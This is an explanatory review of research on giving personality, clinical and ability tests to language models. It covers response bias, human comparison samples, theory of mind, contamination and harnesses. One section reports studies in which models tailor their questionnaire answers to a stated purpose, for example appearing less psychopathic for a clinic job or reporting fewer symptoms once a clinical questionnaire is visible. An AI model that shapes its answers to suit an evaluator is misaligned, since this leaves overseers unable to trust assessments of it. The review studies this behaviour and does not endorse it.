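Khadangi and colleagues then ran 525 sessions to find out what the stories and the scores depend on. The stories were hard to remove. Removing the earlier conversation made little difference, which counts against the idea that a sympathetic therapist had coaxed the story out step by step. Banning words connected with training cut their use by 93 per cent, but the models paraphrased the same content. The themes even appeared in a job-style performance review without a therapist.

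The anxiety scores, however, depended on the therapist's manner. GAD-7 scores were moderate or severe in 80 per cent of sessions with a warm therapist, 96 per cent with one in the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries. An interviewer's manner also affects people's answers, but if it could change the share of people who scored as anxious from none to nearly all, the test would be measuring the interviewer's influence. Khadangi and colleagues don't claim that the models suffer or have a disorder, but they think the behaviour matters in itself because a vulnerable user may see a chatbot that calls itself ashamed and replaceable as a fellow sufferer.

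In the Russian study too, depression and anxiety scores were the least stable across repeated runs and across settings for how randomly the model picks its words, while personality scores hardly changed. Fedorinina and colleagues point out that symptoms also fluctuate more than personality in people. The resemblance may be superficial, because people's symptoms change in response to events and nothing happens to a model between runs. The measure of stability also divides the spread of the scores by their average, so when a model's average is close to zero, even small variation produces a large value. The researchers urge caution about their largest values for this reason.

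### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Repeatable answers can come from a trait or from a habit, such as preferring the right-hand side of the scale. Meyer and colleagues found a way to tell how much each contributes. They gave 56 models a 300-question Big Five inventory for which they already had answers from 20,993 people. They asked each question in a new chat, using the same wording that people had seen.

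The method depends on having questions of both kinds. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism, meaning that agreement indicates more of it, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. So a trait moves the raw answers to the two kinds of question in opposite directions, and a response bias moves them in the same direction. In symbols:

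*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer to one question and *m* the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait level is *θ* (theta), *b* is the response bias, and *ε* is noise. The key, *k*, is +1 for a forward question and −1 for a reverse one. With many questions the noise roughly averages out, so the average answer to the forward questions is *θ* + *b*. For the reverse questions it is 2*m* − *θ* + *b*. Two equations with two unknowns give:

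trait = *m* + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward questions about neuroticism and 3.8 on the reverse ones, before any rescoring, on a five-point scale. Its trait estimate is 3 + ½(4.2 − 3.8) = 3.2, just above the midpoint. Its bias towards agreement, whatever the question says, is ½(4.2 + 3.8) − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward questions would report a high neuroticism score of 4.2. Using only the reverse questions, rescored in the usual way by subtracting from 6, would give the same model a low score of 2.2. Such errors can occur without any intent to mislead, because many questionnaires contain few or no reverse-keyed questions.

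For a whole group, the calculation needs only one number, the correlation *ρ* (rho) between respondents' forward means and their reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and *ρ* is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, *ρ* is positive. Write σ²<sub>θ</sub> for the variance of the trait (how much respondents differ on it) and σ²<sub>b</sub> for the variance of the bias. When trait and bias are independent and the noise has averaged out, *ρ* equals (σ²<sub>b</sub> − σ²<sub>θ</sub>) / (σ²<sub>b</sub> + σ²<sub>θ</sub>), and a little algebra gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

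bias share = σ²<sub>b</sub> / (σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>b</sub>) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

Among people, *ρ* ranged from −0.82 for neuroticism to −0.69 for agreeableness, which gives a bias share of 9 to 16 per cent. Among models, it was positive for all five traits, from +0.61 to +0.81, which gives a bias share of 81 to 90 per cent.

Five of the 56 models gave the same number to all 300 questions. Without them, *ρ* still ranges from +0.55 to +0.74, and the formula gives a bias share of roughly 78 to 87 per cent, so these five models did not produce the whole result. Leaving out the reverse questions that contain a negation also changed almost nothing. The difficulty language models often have with "not" therefore does not seem to explain their trouble with reverse questions.

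Training that rewards pleasing the user doesn't explain the biases well either. It should make models agree too often, but some lean towards disagreement instead. Meyer and colleagues don't know where the biases come from.

### Why biased answers look reliable

The same equation explains why many studies have reported high reliability. Two forward questions share both the trait and the bias, so the covariance of their answers (how much they rise and fall together) is σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>b</sub>. Rescoring a reverse question flips the sign of its bias, so its covariance with a forward question is σ²<sub>θ</sub> − σ²<sub>b</sub>. Bias therefore makes answers look more consistent when all the questions are forward. When half are reverse, the bias terms nearly cancel, and the remaining consistency comes from the trait.

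Meyer and colleagues call this balance response orthogonality. They measured it as the proportion of reverse-keyed questions, with an even split counting as fully balanced, and compared it with the average correlation between questions on 29 scales and tasks. For the models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.95. On scales with almost no reverse-keyed questions, Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would consider good. On balanced scales, consistency fell to about zero. People's answers also became somewhat less consistent as balance improved, but the relationship was much weaker (−0.41), and their answers on balanced scales were still fairly consistent.

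Twenty-four of the 29 scales and tasks concerned risk, and for these the human comparison was a sample of 1,507 people. Some were questionnaires about taking risks, and others asked for actual choices, such as between two lotteries. Such choices don't require a model to describe itself, but their format can still bias the results. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B regardless of its content will appear to seek risk. The test therefore has to include problems in which A is the risky option, and on such balanced tasks the models' consistency disappeared. Their bias was on average larger on the risk scales and tasks than on the personality questionnaires.

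One of these tasks, a set of gambles called "decisions from description", is hard to interpret because the risky option was labelled with one letter in problems about gains and another in problems about losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that did the same would tend to choose the same letter in both kinds of problem, just as it would if it simply preferred that letter. However, the pattern across the 29 scales and tasks doesn't depend on this one, and it held in all ten combinations of prompt and answer format that the researchers tried.

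A result from the Russian study contrasts with Meyer's. Each scale of its Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2, has equal numbers of forward and reverse questions, and alpha was still 0.75 to 0.89. This may be because most of those models were larger than the ones in Meyer's sample. But they also saw the whole questionnaire at once, so they could make later answers consistent with earlier ones. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, one recurring reason was to avoid contradictions. Models can't always explain their own behaviour correctly, but if this explanation is right, the alpha reflects the coherence of a single piece of text. Meyer's group did show models the earlier questions, and the bias pattern remained, though only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

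### Whether better models are less biased

Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Among these, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend could have been due to chance. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Their bias, averaged over the scales that had enough questions of both kinds, was about half that of the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48 on the study's index). It matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about double the median person's on openness and extraversion.

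Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the average of all the people, and even the best models fall short by that measure. This seems too strict, because if one person leans towards yes and another towards no, their biases can cancel out in the average. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and by that standard some of the proprietary models' answers look fairly ordinary.

Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, as the researchers say. The figure of 81 to 90 per cent describes differences within a sample of mostly small open-weight models, so it would need checking before being applied to a current commercial model. Once the researchers had removed the bias, those models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. GPT-5's conscientiousness score of 4.69 appears to fall outside that cluster.

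### Whether the five factors reappear

If the Big Five described models as they describe people, answers from many models should fall into the same five groups. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested this on 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the questions in five inventories made sense for a language model. The original wordings, written for people, did not, but versions adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to all 244 models.

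Among these models, four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another. A model's score on one of the four predicted the other three almost exactly, so separate scores add almost no information. In people, the five traits are distinct enough that a kind person may well be disorganised.

Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variation in scores. This is compatible with classifiers recognising a model more than 80 per cent of the time, because a classifier can use small, regular quirks in 157 separate answers. Averaging the answers into five trait scores removes most of those quirks. Nine models are also much easier to tell apart than 244.

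*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* goes beyond the Big Five, using 45 questionnaires on subjects such as empathy and well-being. The researchers gave each of the 50 models one score per questionnaire. The first dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models, and the second for 12.0 per cent. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires had a correlation with the first dimension above 0.5 or below -0.5. A study that reports a model's empathy, mindfulness and need for certainty as three separate findings may therefore be measuring much the same thing each time.

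The researchers named it the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, they asked the models to answer the same questions the way a typical human would. On some questions, the models disagreed with one another much less when answering this way, and their ordinary answers to those questions correlated strongly with the Pinocchio dimension (*r* = 0.86). Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated about 300 of the questions. Models that scored high on the dimension agreed more with questions about inner life and less with questions where agreeing makes a good impression. The second difference was larger.

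A model's brand is a poor predictor of its score. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of any model, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. The gap between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash was even larger.

Together, the properties that the students rated explain only 22.1 per cent of the differences in how the questions relate to the dimension. Response bias could well be part of the rest. The researchers weighted the questions by how the models had answered them, not by the questionnaires' scoring keys. If models differ mainly in their tendency to choose high numbers, such weights can turn that tendency into the first dimension of many questionnaires at once. Separating forward from reverse questions, as Meyer and colleagues do, would show how much of the 47.1 per cent remains.

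### Desirable answers and deliberate faking

Balancing the questions doesn't remove the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, which is different from response bias. A model that picks answers to look agreeable, or that post-training has shaped to sound agreeable, agrees with "I forgive easily" and disagrees with "I start quarrels". An agreeable person answers the same way, so the equation counts these answers as evidence of the trait. Much of the 10 to 19 per cent of variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to the trait may therefore come from this tendency.

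Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that this training moved their scores systematically closer to what people consider desirable. If some models have had more of this training than others, that could also help explain why four traits merged into one.

The Eysenck inventory includes a "lie scale" to detect people who make themselves look better than they are. It asks about small failings that nearly everybody has, such as gossiping or losing one's temper, and someone who denies them all is probably not being frank. In the Russian study, 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on this scale. But that inference depends on the respondent having lived a human life, and a chatbot that says it has never lost its temper may be telling the truth. Fedorinina and colleagues treat the raised scores as a sign of post-training and do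 not suggest that the models were lying.

People also fake their answers on purpose, for instance to get a job or a lighter sentence. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in seven models, using about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each of three dark traits, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each scenario offers two responses typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The order is random, so a tendency to pick one position can't systematically raise the score.

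In the baseline condition, the models were told that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Other prompts described an assessment with something at stake, without telling the model how to answer. When the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment centre, most models scored lower than at baseline on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy. When it was for a senior management job that involved making decisions that hurt employees, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, while psychopathy scores changed less predictably. Court settings had weaker and more mixed effects.

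In a further experiment, Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to appear ruthless for the management job. Scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models, so the modest increases with the subtler prompts weren't due to an inability to sound ruthless. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since 37 to 61 per cent of its answers were missing under explicit instructions, mostly when the prompt told it to feign severe mental impairment in court.

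"Faking" may be the wrong word for this, because it implies that the private answers were the true ones, which the experiment doesn't establish. The prompts also cast the model as a human job applicant or defendant, and a model that answers as such a person would is arguably just following the prompt. Popa and colleagues also did not test reworded prompts. Whatever the explanation, anyone who screens models for dark traits with a questionnaire whose purpose is clear may get answers tailored to that purpose. ChatGPT and Grok, which reported far fewer symptoms once they saw a whole clinical questionnaire, may have tailored their answers without being told its purpose.

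### Whether a biased questionnaire means there is no disposition

Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early from their result that models lack dispositions. Many of their questions assume a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"), and better questions might reveal stable tendencies that these miss.

A high bias share also needs cautious interpretation, because it can result from large bias or from models hardly differing in the trait. For example, a human group with a trait variance of 0.88 and a bias variance of 0.12 has a bias share of 12 per cent. If the bias variance stayed the same but the trait variance fell to 0.02, as might happen among models if every developer trained for the same polite assistant, the share would rise to 86 per cent. The models in this second group could all be extremely agreeable, and reliably so, but a method based on the differences between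 them couldn't show it.

This can't be the full explanation for the open-weight models, whose biases were larger than people's in absolute terms, but it is much more plausible for the proprietary models, which have smaller biases and similar training. The high agreeableness of GPT-4o and GPT-5 could then be a real disposition that they share or a shared way of talking about themselves, since either would produce the same questionnaire score.

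The response biases are fairly stable within a model, at least within one type of questionnaire, so they are also dispositions in a loose sense, though not the same thing as neuroticism. A developer would want to know if a model tends to choose whatever option is at one end of a scale, because this could distort its ratings of job applicants or essays.

The thermometer comparison, however, assumes that there is something stable to measure. Models are designed to adapt to their context, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether they have any stable tendencies beyond those that training produced deliberately, such as helpfulness, or by accident, such as flattery. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLMs Aren't Human*, arguing that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. If they are right, better-balanced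 questionnaires won't find a human trait in models, though they might find something else worth measuring.

Researchers have begun to try other methods. One team collects a model's judgements of more than 100,000 words and statistically separates what all models share, what is bias, and what is specific to one model. Another classifies open-ended replies to many paraphrases of the same proposition, which avoids the bias that an answer scale can introduce. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the questions while leaving their wording alone, a simpler fix that nobody has tested yet.

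Designing a questionnaire specifically for language models doesn't guarantee that their answers will match their behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire built around things that language models do, and the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour.

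## Ability tests scored against human samples

Ability tests have right answers, so they don't depend on how well a model can describe itself. But a score of 70 per cent means little without human scores to compare it with. To claim that an AI system reasons or remembers as well as a person, researchers have to choose tasks that represent human thinking, a rule for combining the scores, and a comparison group of people. Two teams have recently proposed full schemes, which differ on most of these choices.

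### Two maps of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper, co-authored by Kevin McGrew, bases its list of adult abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll framework. It divides ability into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, and each domain into narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 per cent each, with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

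| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are the scores as of October 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training remembers nothing from earlier conversations unless other software saves it.

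In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide abilities differently. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. They add two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties, and world knowledge comes under memory. The team leaves speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but still wants testers to record it.

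DeepMind's scheme gives a system a percentile for each faculty, the percentage of people in a human sample that it outperforms, and doesn't combine these into a total score. So far the scheme is only a proposal, and the profiles in the paper are of invented systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing tests are good enough to produce profiles of real systems, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

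Both teams deliberately measure only what a system can accomplish. DeepMind's scheme does not assess how a system gets its answers, and it leaves tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, to separate tests.

### What a total conceals

Suppose two systems take the Hendrycks tests. System A gets 6 points out of 10 in each of the ten domains. System B gets 10 points in six of them (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, vision, hearing and speed) and none in reasoning or the three kinds of memory. Both score 60 per cent in total. System B could transcribe a patient's account of an illness perfectly and answer textbook questions about it, but it couldn't retain a correction until the next appointment. System A would do all of these tasks moderately badly.

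The totals match because the scoring rule adds points, so a high score in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give System A 6 out of 10 and both System B and GPT-5 zero. That rule seems too harsh for a system that can do so much, but the data alone can't determine which rule to use. Equal weights are also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to reward breadth. They say the total isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will automate.

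Separate percentiles avoid this problem but are easy to misread. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This holds for each faculty taken alone, but not necessarily for all ten together. If human scores follow bell curves and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform half the people on any one faculty but only about one in eleven on all ten.

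Percentiles also exaggerate small differences when most people score alike. If nearly everyone gets 14 out of 14 on an easy test, a system that gets 13 lands near the bottom of the human distribution. Calling that a serious weakness without giving the raw scores would be misleading.

### Which people, and how many

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "well-educated adult" in their definition and award points for solving tasks, so the total doesn't depend on how any sample of people performed. DeepMind's percentiles require a human sample, for which Burnell and colleagues propose demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

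Many published comparisons use much weaker human samples. The human figure for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, came from crowd workers. The one for MATH, a set of competition problems, came from six university students, from whom we can infer little about adults in general.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that humans solve 100 per cent of the environments. That shows people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't show how a system ranks against individual people. Ten testers who each solve 40 per cent of a set of puzzles could together solve all of them, and a system that solved 60 per cent would outscore every tester. To calculate a system's percentile, researchers need each person's score.

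The error in a percentile that comes from sampling is easy to calculate. If a system outperforms a share *p* of the population and researchers test *n* people at random, the share it outperforms in the sample varies around *p* with this standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Near the median, *p* is 0.5, so the standard error is about 9 percentile points with 30 people and about 1.6 with 1,000. The usual 95 per cent range is roughly two standard errors either side. A system that scores at the 50th percentile could therefore be anywhere from the 32nd to the 68th with the small sample, but only from the 47th to the 53rd with the large one.

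Claims about the top of the range need even more people. A system at the 95th percentile has about a one in five chance of beating all 30 people in a sample (0.95 to the power of 30 is 0.21), so beating all 30 can't support a claim that the system is at the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample as a standard because it's hard to put an error range on a maximum.

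These calculations leave out the choice of population. Suppose a system is at the 50th percentile among adults with an upper secondary education. If a fifth of all adults don't have one, and the system outperforms 80 per cent of them, it is at the 56th percentile among all adults (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80). Changing the population moves the result by 6 points, nearly four times the standard error with 1,000 people. Motivation can matter just as much. If most people in a sample click through the questions to collect their fee, a larger sample recruited the same way gives a more precise result but still underestimates how well people perform when they try.

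### Whether people and models did the same test

It is hard to give people and models equal conditions on classic laboratory tasks. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted 13 of these tasks to text, gave them to 54 open-weight models, and compared the results with data from earlier human studies. In one task, the models repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit lists correctly and people 33 per cent, but people had to recall the digits, while the models still had them in their input. When the task was to repeat three digits backwards, people got 96 per cent of the lists right and the models only 61 per cent, even though the models still had the digits in their input.

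Similarly, when given a list of 16 words, the models recalled 13.5 on average at the first attempt, while people recalled 7.2. Over five attempts, people improved and the models got slightly worse. Practice would not help a model that can copy the words from its prompt, and Hou and colleagues warn against treating either result as a measure of memory capacity.

The researchers also didn't test any people on the text versions, so a difference from the human data could come from the models or from the change of format. This probably limits the comparison more than anything else in the study, and fixing it would only require giving people the same text.

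### When people disagree with the answer key

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that even a fair comparison of scores often measures the wrong thing. They distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which means giving similar answers, making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. A system could be human-level at mathematics while using methods no person would use, and a system that made the mistakes people make could be human-like but score badly.

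Researchers took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and had 117 people answer them, to see whether existing tests could measure human likeness at all. The items covered subjects such as irony, moral judgement and what characters in a story believe. Participants rated each answer option on a slider from 0 to 100 and used another slider to report how confident they were. The separate sliders allowed the researchers to distinguish a confident judgement that something is half true from uncertainty.

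On average, people agreed with the benchmark's official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was 88 per cent on a set of ethical questions described as simple, but only 45 per cent on a test of whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would be expected to give 50 per cent. People rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 22. The official answer was "unsupportive", so a model that got this item right would be disagreeing with most people.

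The study collected 2,685 responses for 270 items, or about ten per item. That is enough to suggest that an official answer is doubtful, but it shows only roughly how opinion divides, since the standard error of a 50–50 split among ten people is about 16 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing context, because nobody can be sure how supportive a remark about quotations is without knowing the conversation around it.

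Ying and colleagues want researchers to compare the full distribution of a model's answers with the human distribution in cases like this. Suppose 60 per cent of people consider an act permissible. If the majority answer is counted as correct, a model that always answers "permissible" scores 100 per cent, while a model that answers "permissible" in 60 per cent of runs scores 60 per cent, even though its answers match the human split exactly.

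The inconsistent model isn't obviously more human, though. The human split comes from different people, most of whom would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model that gives a different answer in 40 per cent of runs resembles the group but not a typical person in it. That would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but it would probably frustrate someone asking for moral advice. As with questionnaires, the comparison depends on whether the model stands for one person or many.

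Ying and colleagues limit their argument to tests of human likeness. They accept that copying human mistakes may do harm in tasks with a standard of correctness, such as proving theorems.

### Equal marks and different mistakes

Average scores can hide large differences even when the correct answers aren't in dispute. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice questions. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. The average marks were close, about 71 per cent for the students and 76 per cent for the chatbots, but results on individual questions differed widely.

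| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the two sets of percentages is about −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard would not help predict which ones the chatbots got wrong.

Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for such questions using differential item functioning, a method that exam boards use to find unfair questions. For example, a mathematics question with difficult wording may put second-language speakers at a disadvantage even if they are just as good at mathematics. To detect this, the analyst matches people on their marks for the rest of the test, then checks whether one group is still more likely to get this question right. This tests measurement invariance one question at a time. Using one version of the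 method, Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions. Chatbots did better than expected on four of these and worse on six.

With so many flagged questions, the matching becomes doubtful. A chatbot and a student may both have 15 right answers on the rest of the test, but if they got different questions right, it's hard to say that they are equally good at chemistry. The 120 chatbot attempts also came from only six systems, and the older versions did much worse than the newer ones, so the exact percentages would change with other chatbots. It still matters to anyone setting an exam that an AI system with the same mark as a student may get questions wrong that the student would get right.

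Researchers who check only whether models show the same psychological effect as people can also call models human-like when their error rates are very different. In the n-back task, the test-taker sees a sequence of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to claim a match wrongly when the letter appeared recently but in the wrong place. But Hou and colleagues found that models also claimed a match for 33 per cent of other non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people.

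In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears and ignore the word, which may name another colour. The text version replaced coloured ink with a label. Conflicting words lowered people's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent and the models' from 93 to 56 per cent. The difference shrank in larger models, and among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters it was small enough to be due to chance. The excess of false matches in the n-back task did not shrink with size. But three models that work through a problem before answering told true matches from misleading ones better than people did. The other 51 had to answer immediately, and Hou and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models, so these errors may not be typical of the systems most people use.

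### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows. Researchers have probably argued more about this than about any other human ability in language models. The standard test is a false-belief story. For example, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother then moves them to a bag. The test asks where Maya will look for them. A person who answers "in the drawer" has apparently kept Maya's belief separate from the facts.

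In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 could solve many stories in which a character holds a false belief. Tomer Ullman found that a slightly earlier model failed after small changes to such stories, such as making a closed container transparent so that the character could see inside. The failures suggested that the model had learned the story's usual pattern and gave the usual answer. They didn't show that every model would do so, and both findings concern systems now several generations old.

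A good test includes stories where the character's belief is true. If Maya watches her brother move the keys to the bag, she will look for them there. A system that always names the first hiding place gets every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, so a test needs both kinds to detect this strategy. Hou and colleagues used both and collected free-form answers from the models.

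| Stories | People correct | Models correct (average of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 98% | 77% |
| True belief | 99% | 89% |

The average is misleading here as well. Depending on how the researchers presented the stories, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly. Of the nine largest models, only two fell below the human average on false-belief stories. Whether "language models have a theory of mind" on this test depends on the models chosen and, for many of them, on how the question is presented. The researchers also counted a reply as wrong if they could not extract a location from it.

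Results on harder questions were less clear. Some involved beliefs about other beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Maya knows about her brother's plans, with up to seven levels of nesting. People's accuracy fell faster than the models' as levels were added. Hou and colleagues don't conclude from this that the models reason better about nested beliefs, because the models did better on these questions than on equally nested control questions at some levels and worse at others.

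Newer benchmarks use more ambiguous social situations, where people agree much less than they do about Maya's keys. Ying and colleagues studied two theory-of-mind benchmarks among others. If their overall figure weights each benchmark equally, people agreed with the official answers on these two only about 68 per cent of the time. A model that scored 90 per cent would be better than people at predicting the official answer, which may or may not mean that it understands people better.

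The two cognitive frameworks also give theory of mind different importance. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of five skills within on-the-spot reasoning, a domain worth 10 per cent in total. In DeepMind's scheme it fits naturally under social cognition, which has its own percentile. A system that was excellent at solving equations but consistently misread people would lose little in the first scheme and show an obvious weakness in the second.

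### Test questions in the training data

False-belief stories have been in psychology textbooks since the 1980s, and the ones Hou and colleagues used came word for word from a published human study. They did not test whether the models had met them in training. This problem, called contamination, affects every public test, and its effect can be large. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would solve a share *p* of new ones, its expected mark is:

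mark = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A model that can solve 60 per cent of new questions and has memorised 30 per cent of the test will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. Researchers can't tell from the score alone that memorisation added 12 points. They could find out by testing the model on new questions, provided that people also take both sets. Otherwise, a fall in the model's score might only mean that the new questions are harder.

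Besides memorisation of exact wording, another concern is that superficial changes to a question can affect a model's score. Kearns cites studies in which models' results changed sharply after researchers paraphrased questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. A student who understands an arithmetic problem can still solve it when the names change.

DeepMind's answer is to keep the test questions private and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. This works only while the questions stay private, and outsiders have to trust the people who hold them. Hendrycks and colleagues specify skills instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write new questions. That makes memorising answers harder, but two testers who write different questions may give the same system different scores.

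### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software used to run it on the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, while the higher score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with that particular software.

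Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system anyway. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model then becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves its software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This seems acceptable for someone deciding whether to use a system. But a comparison with people also requires deciding which tools the people can use, and few human samples have had the tools that current AI systems have.

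Scores can also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best result was about half a per cent. Six months later, it was 63 per cent even on the standard harness. On the Hendrycks scale, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. A statement that AI cannot do something people find easy therefore needs a date and the name of a system. But the underlying ability may not have improved as fast as the scores, because developers can see which tests their models fail and train for similar ones.

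### Whether the same abilities lie behind the scores

Working memory counts as one ability in people because their scores on different working-memory tasks correlate. Models' scores on the same tasks may not correlate. Hou and colleagues tested this by sorting their 13 tasks into five groups by the ability each was designed to measure in people, then trying to predict the scores of unfamiliar model families.

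The researchers first predicted a model's score on each task from its general level on the other 12, then added its scores on tasks from the same psychological group. If working memory were a distinct ability in models, a model's digit-span score should help to predict its n-back score better than its general level alone. Adding the same-group scores reduced the prediction error by only 3 per cent, and the uncertainty was large enough that they might not have helped at all. About 15 per cent of the 600,600 possible ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well as the psychological grouping.

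The models' general level of performance mostly followed their size. A single dimension accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Scores on the digit-span and n-back tasks correlated at 0.32 among people and 0.08 among models. This looks like a different structure, but the overall comparison between people and models was too uncertain to confirm it. With 23 model families and a handful of tasks per group, the study could have missed a real grouping.

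*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses the 14,042 questions of MMLU and estimates a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability in science, technology and mathematics and their ability in all other subjects. The two therefore share about 93 per cent of their variation, so a model that is good at physics is almost certain to be good at history compared with other models. The same cannot be assumed of people, who have limited time to study and tend to specialise. The two abilities are not quite identical in models, since separate scores predicted new answers slightly better than a single score did.

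A label such as "working memory" can accurately describe a task without describing what makes some models better at it.

### What the same performance leaves open

Even a system that matched people on every question, including their errors and disagreements, might work differently, because different processes can produce the same answers. Ying and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. One can describe a system by the problem it solves, by the steps and representations it uses to solve it, or by the physical parts that carry out those steps. Comparing answers mainly gives information about the problem being solved. A system that says Maya will look in the drawer might represent her belief, follow a rule about people who leave rooms, or remember the story.

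Comparing errors can rule out some of these explanations. If a system still answers correctly when Maya watches the keys being moved, it isn't just naming the first hiding place. Each test like this rules out only one explanation, and a capable system may use different methods for different stories.

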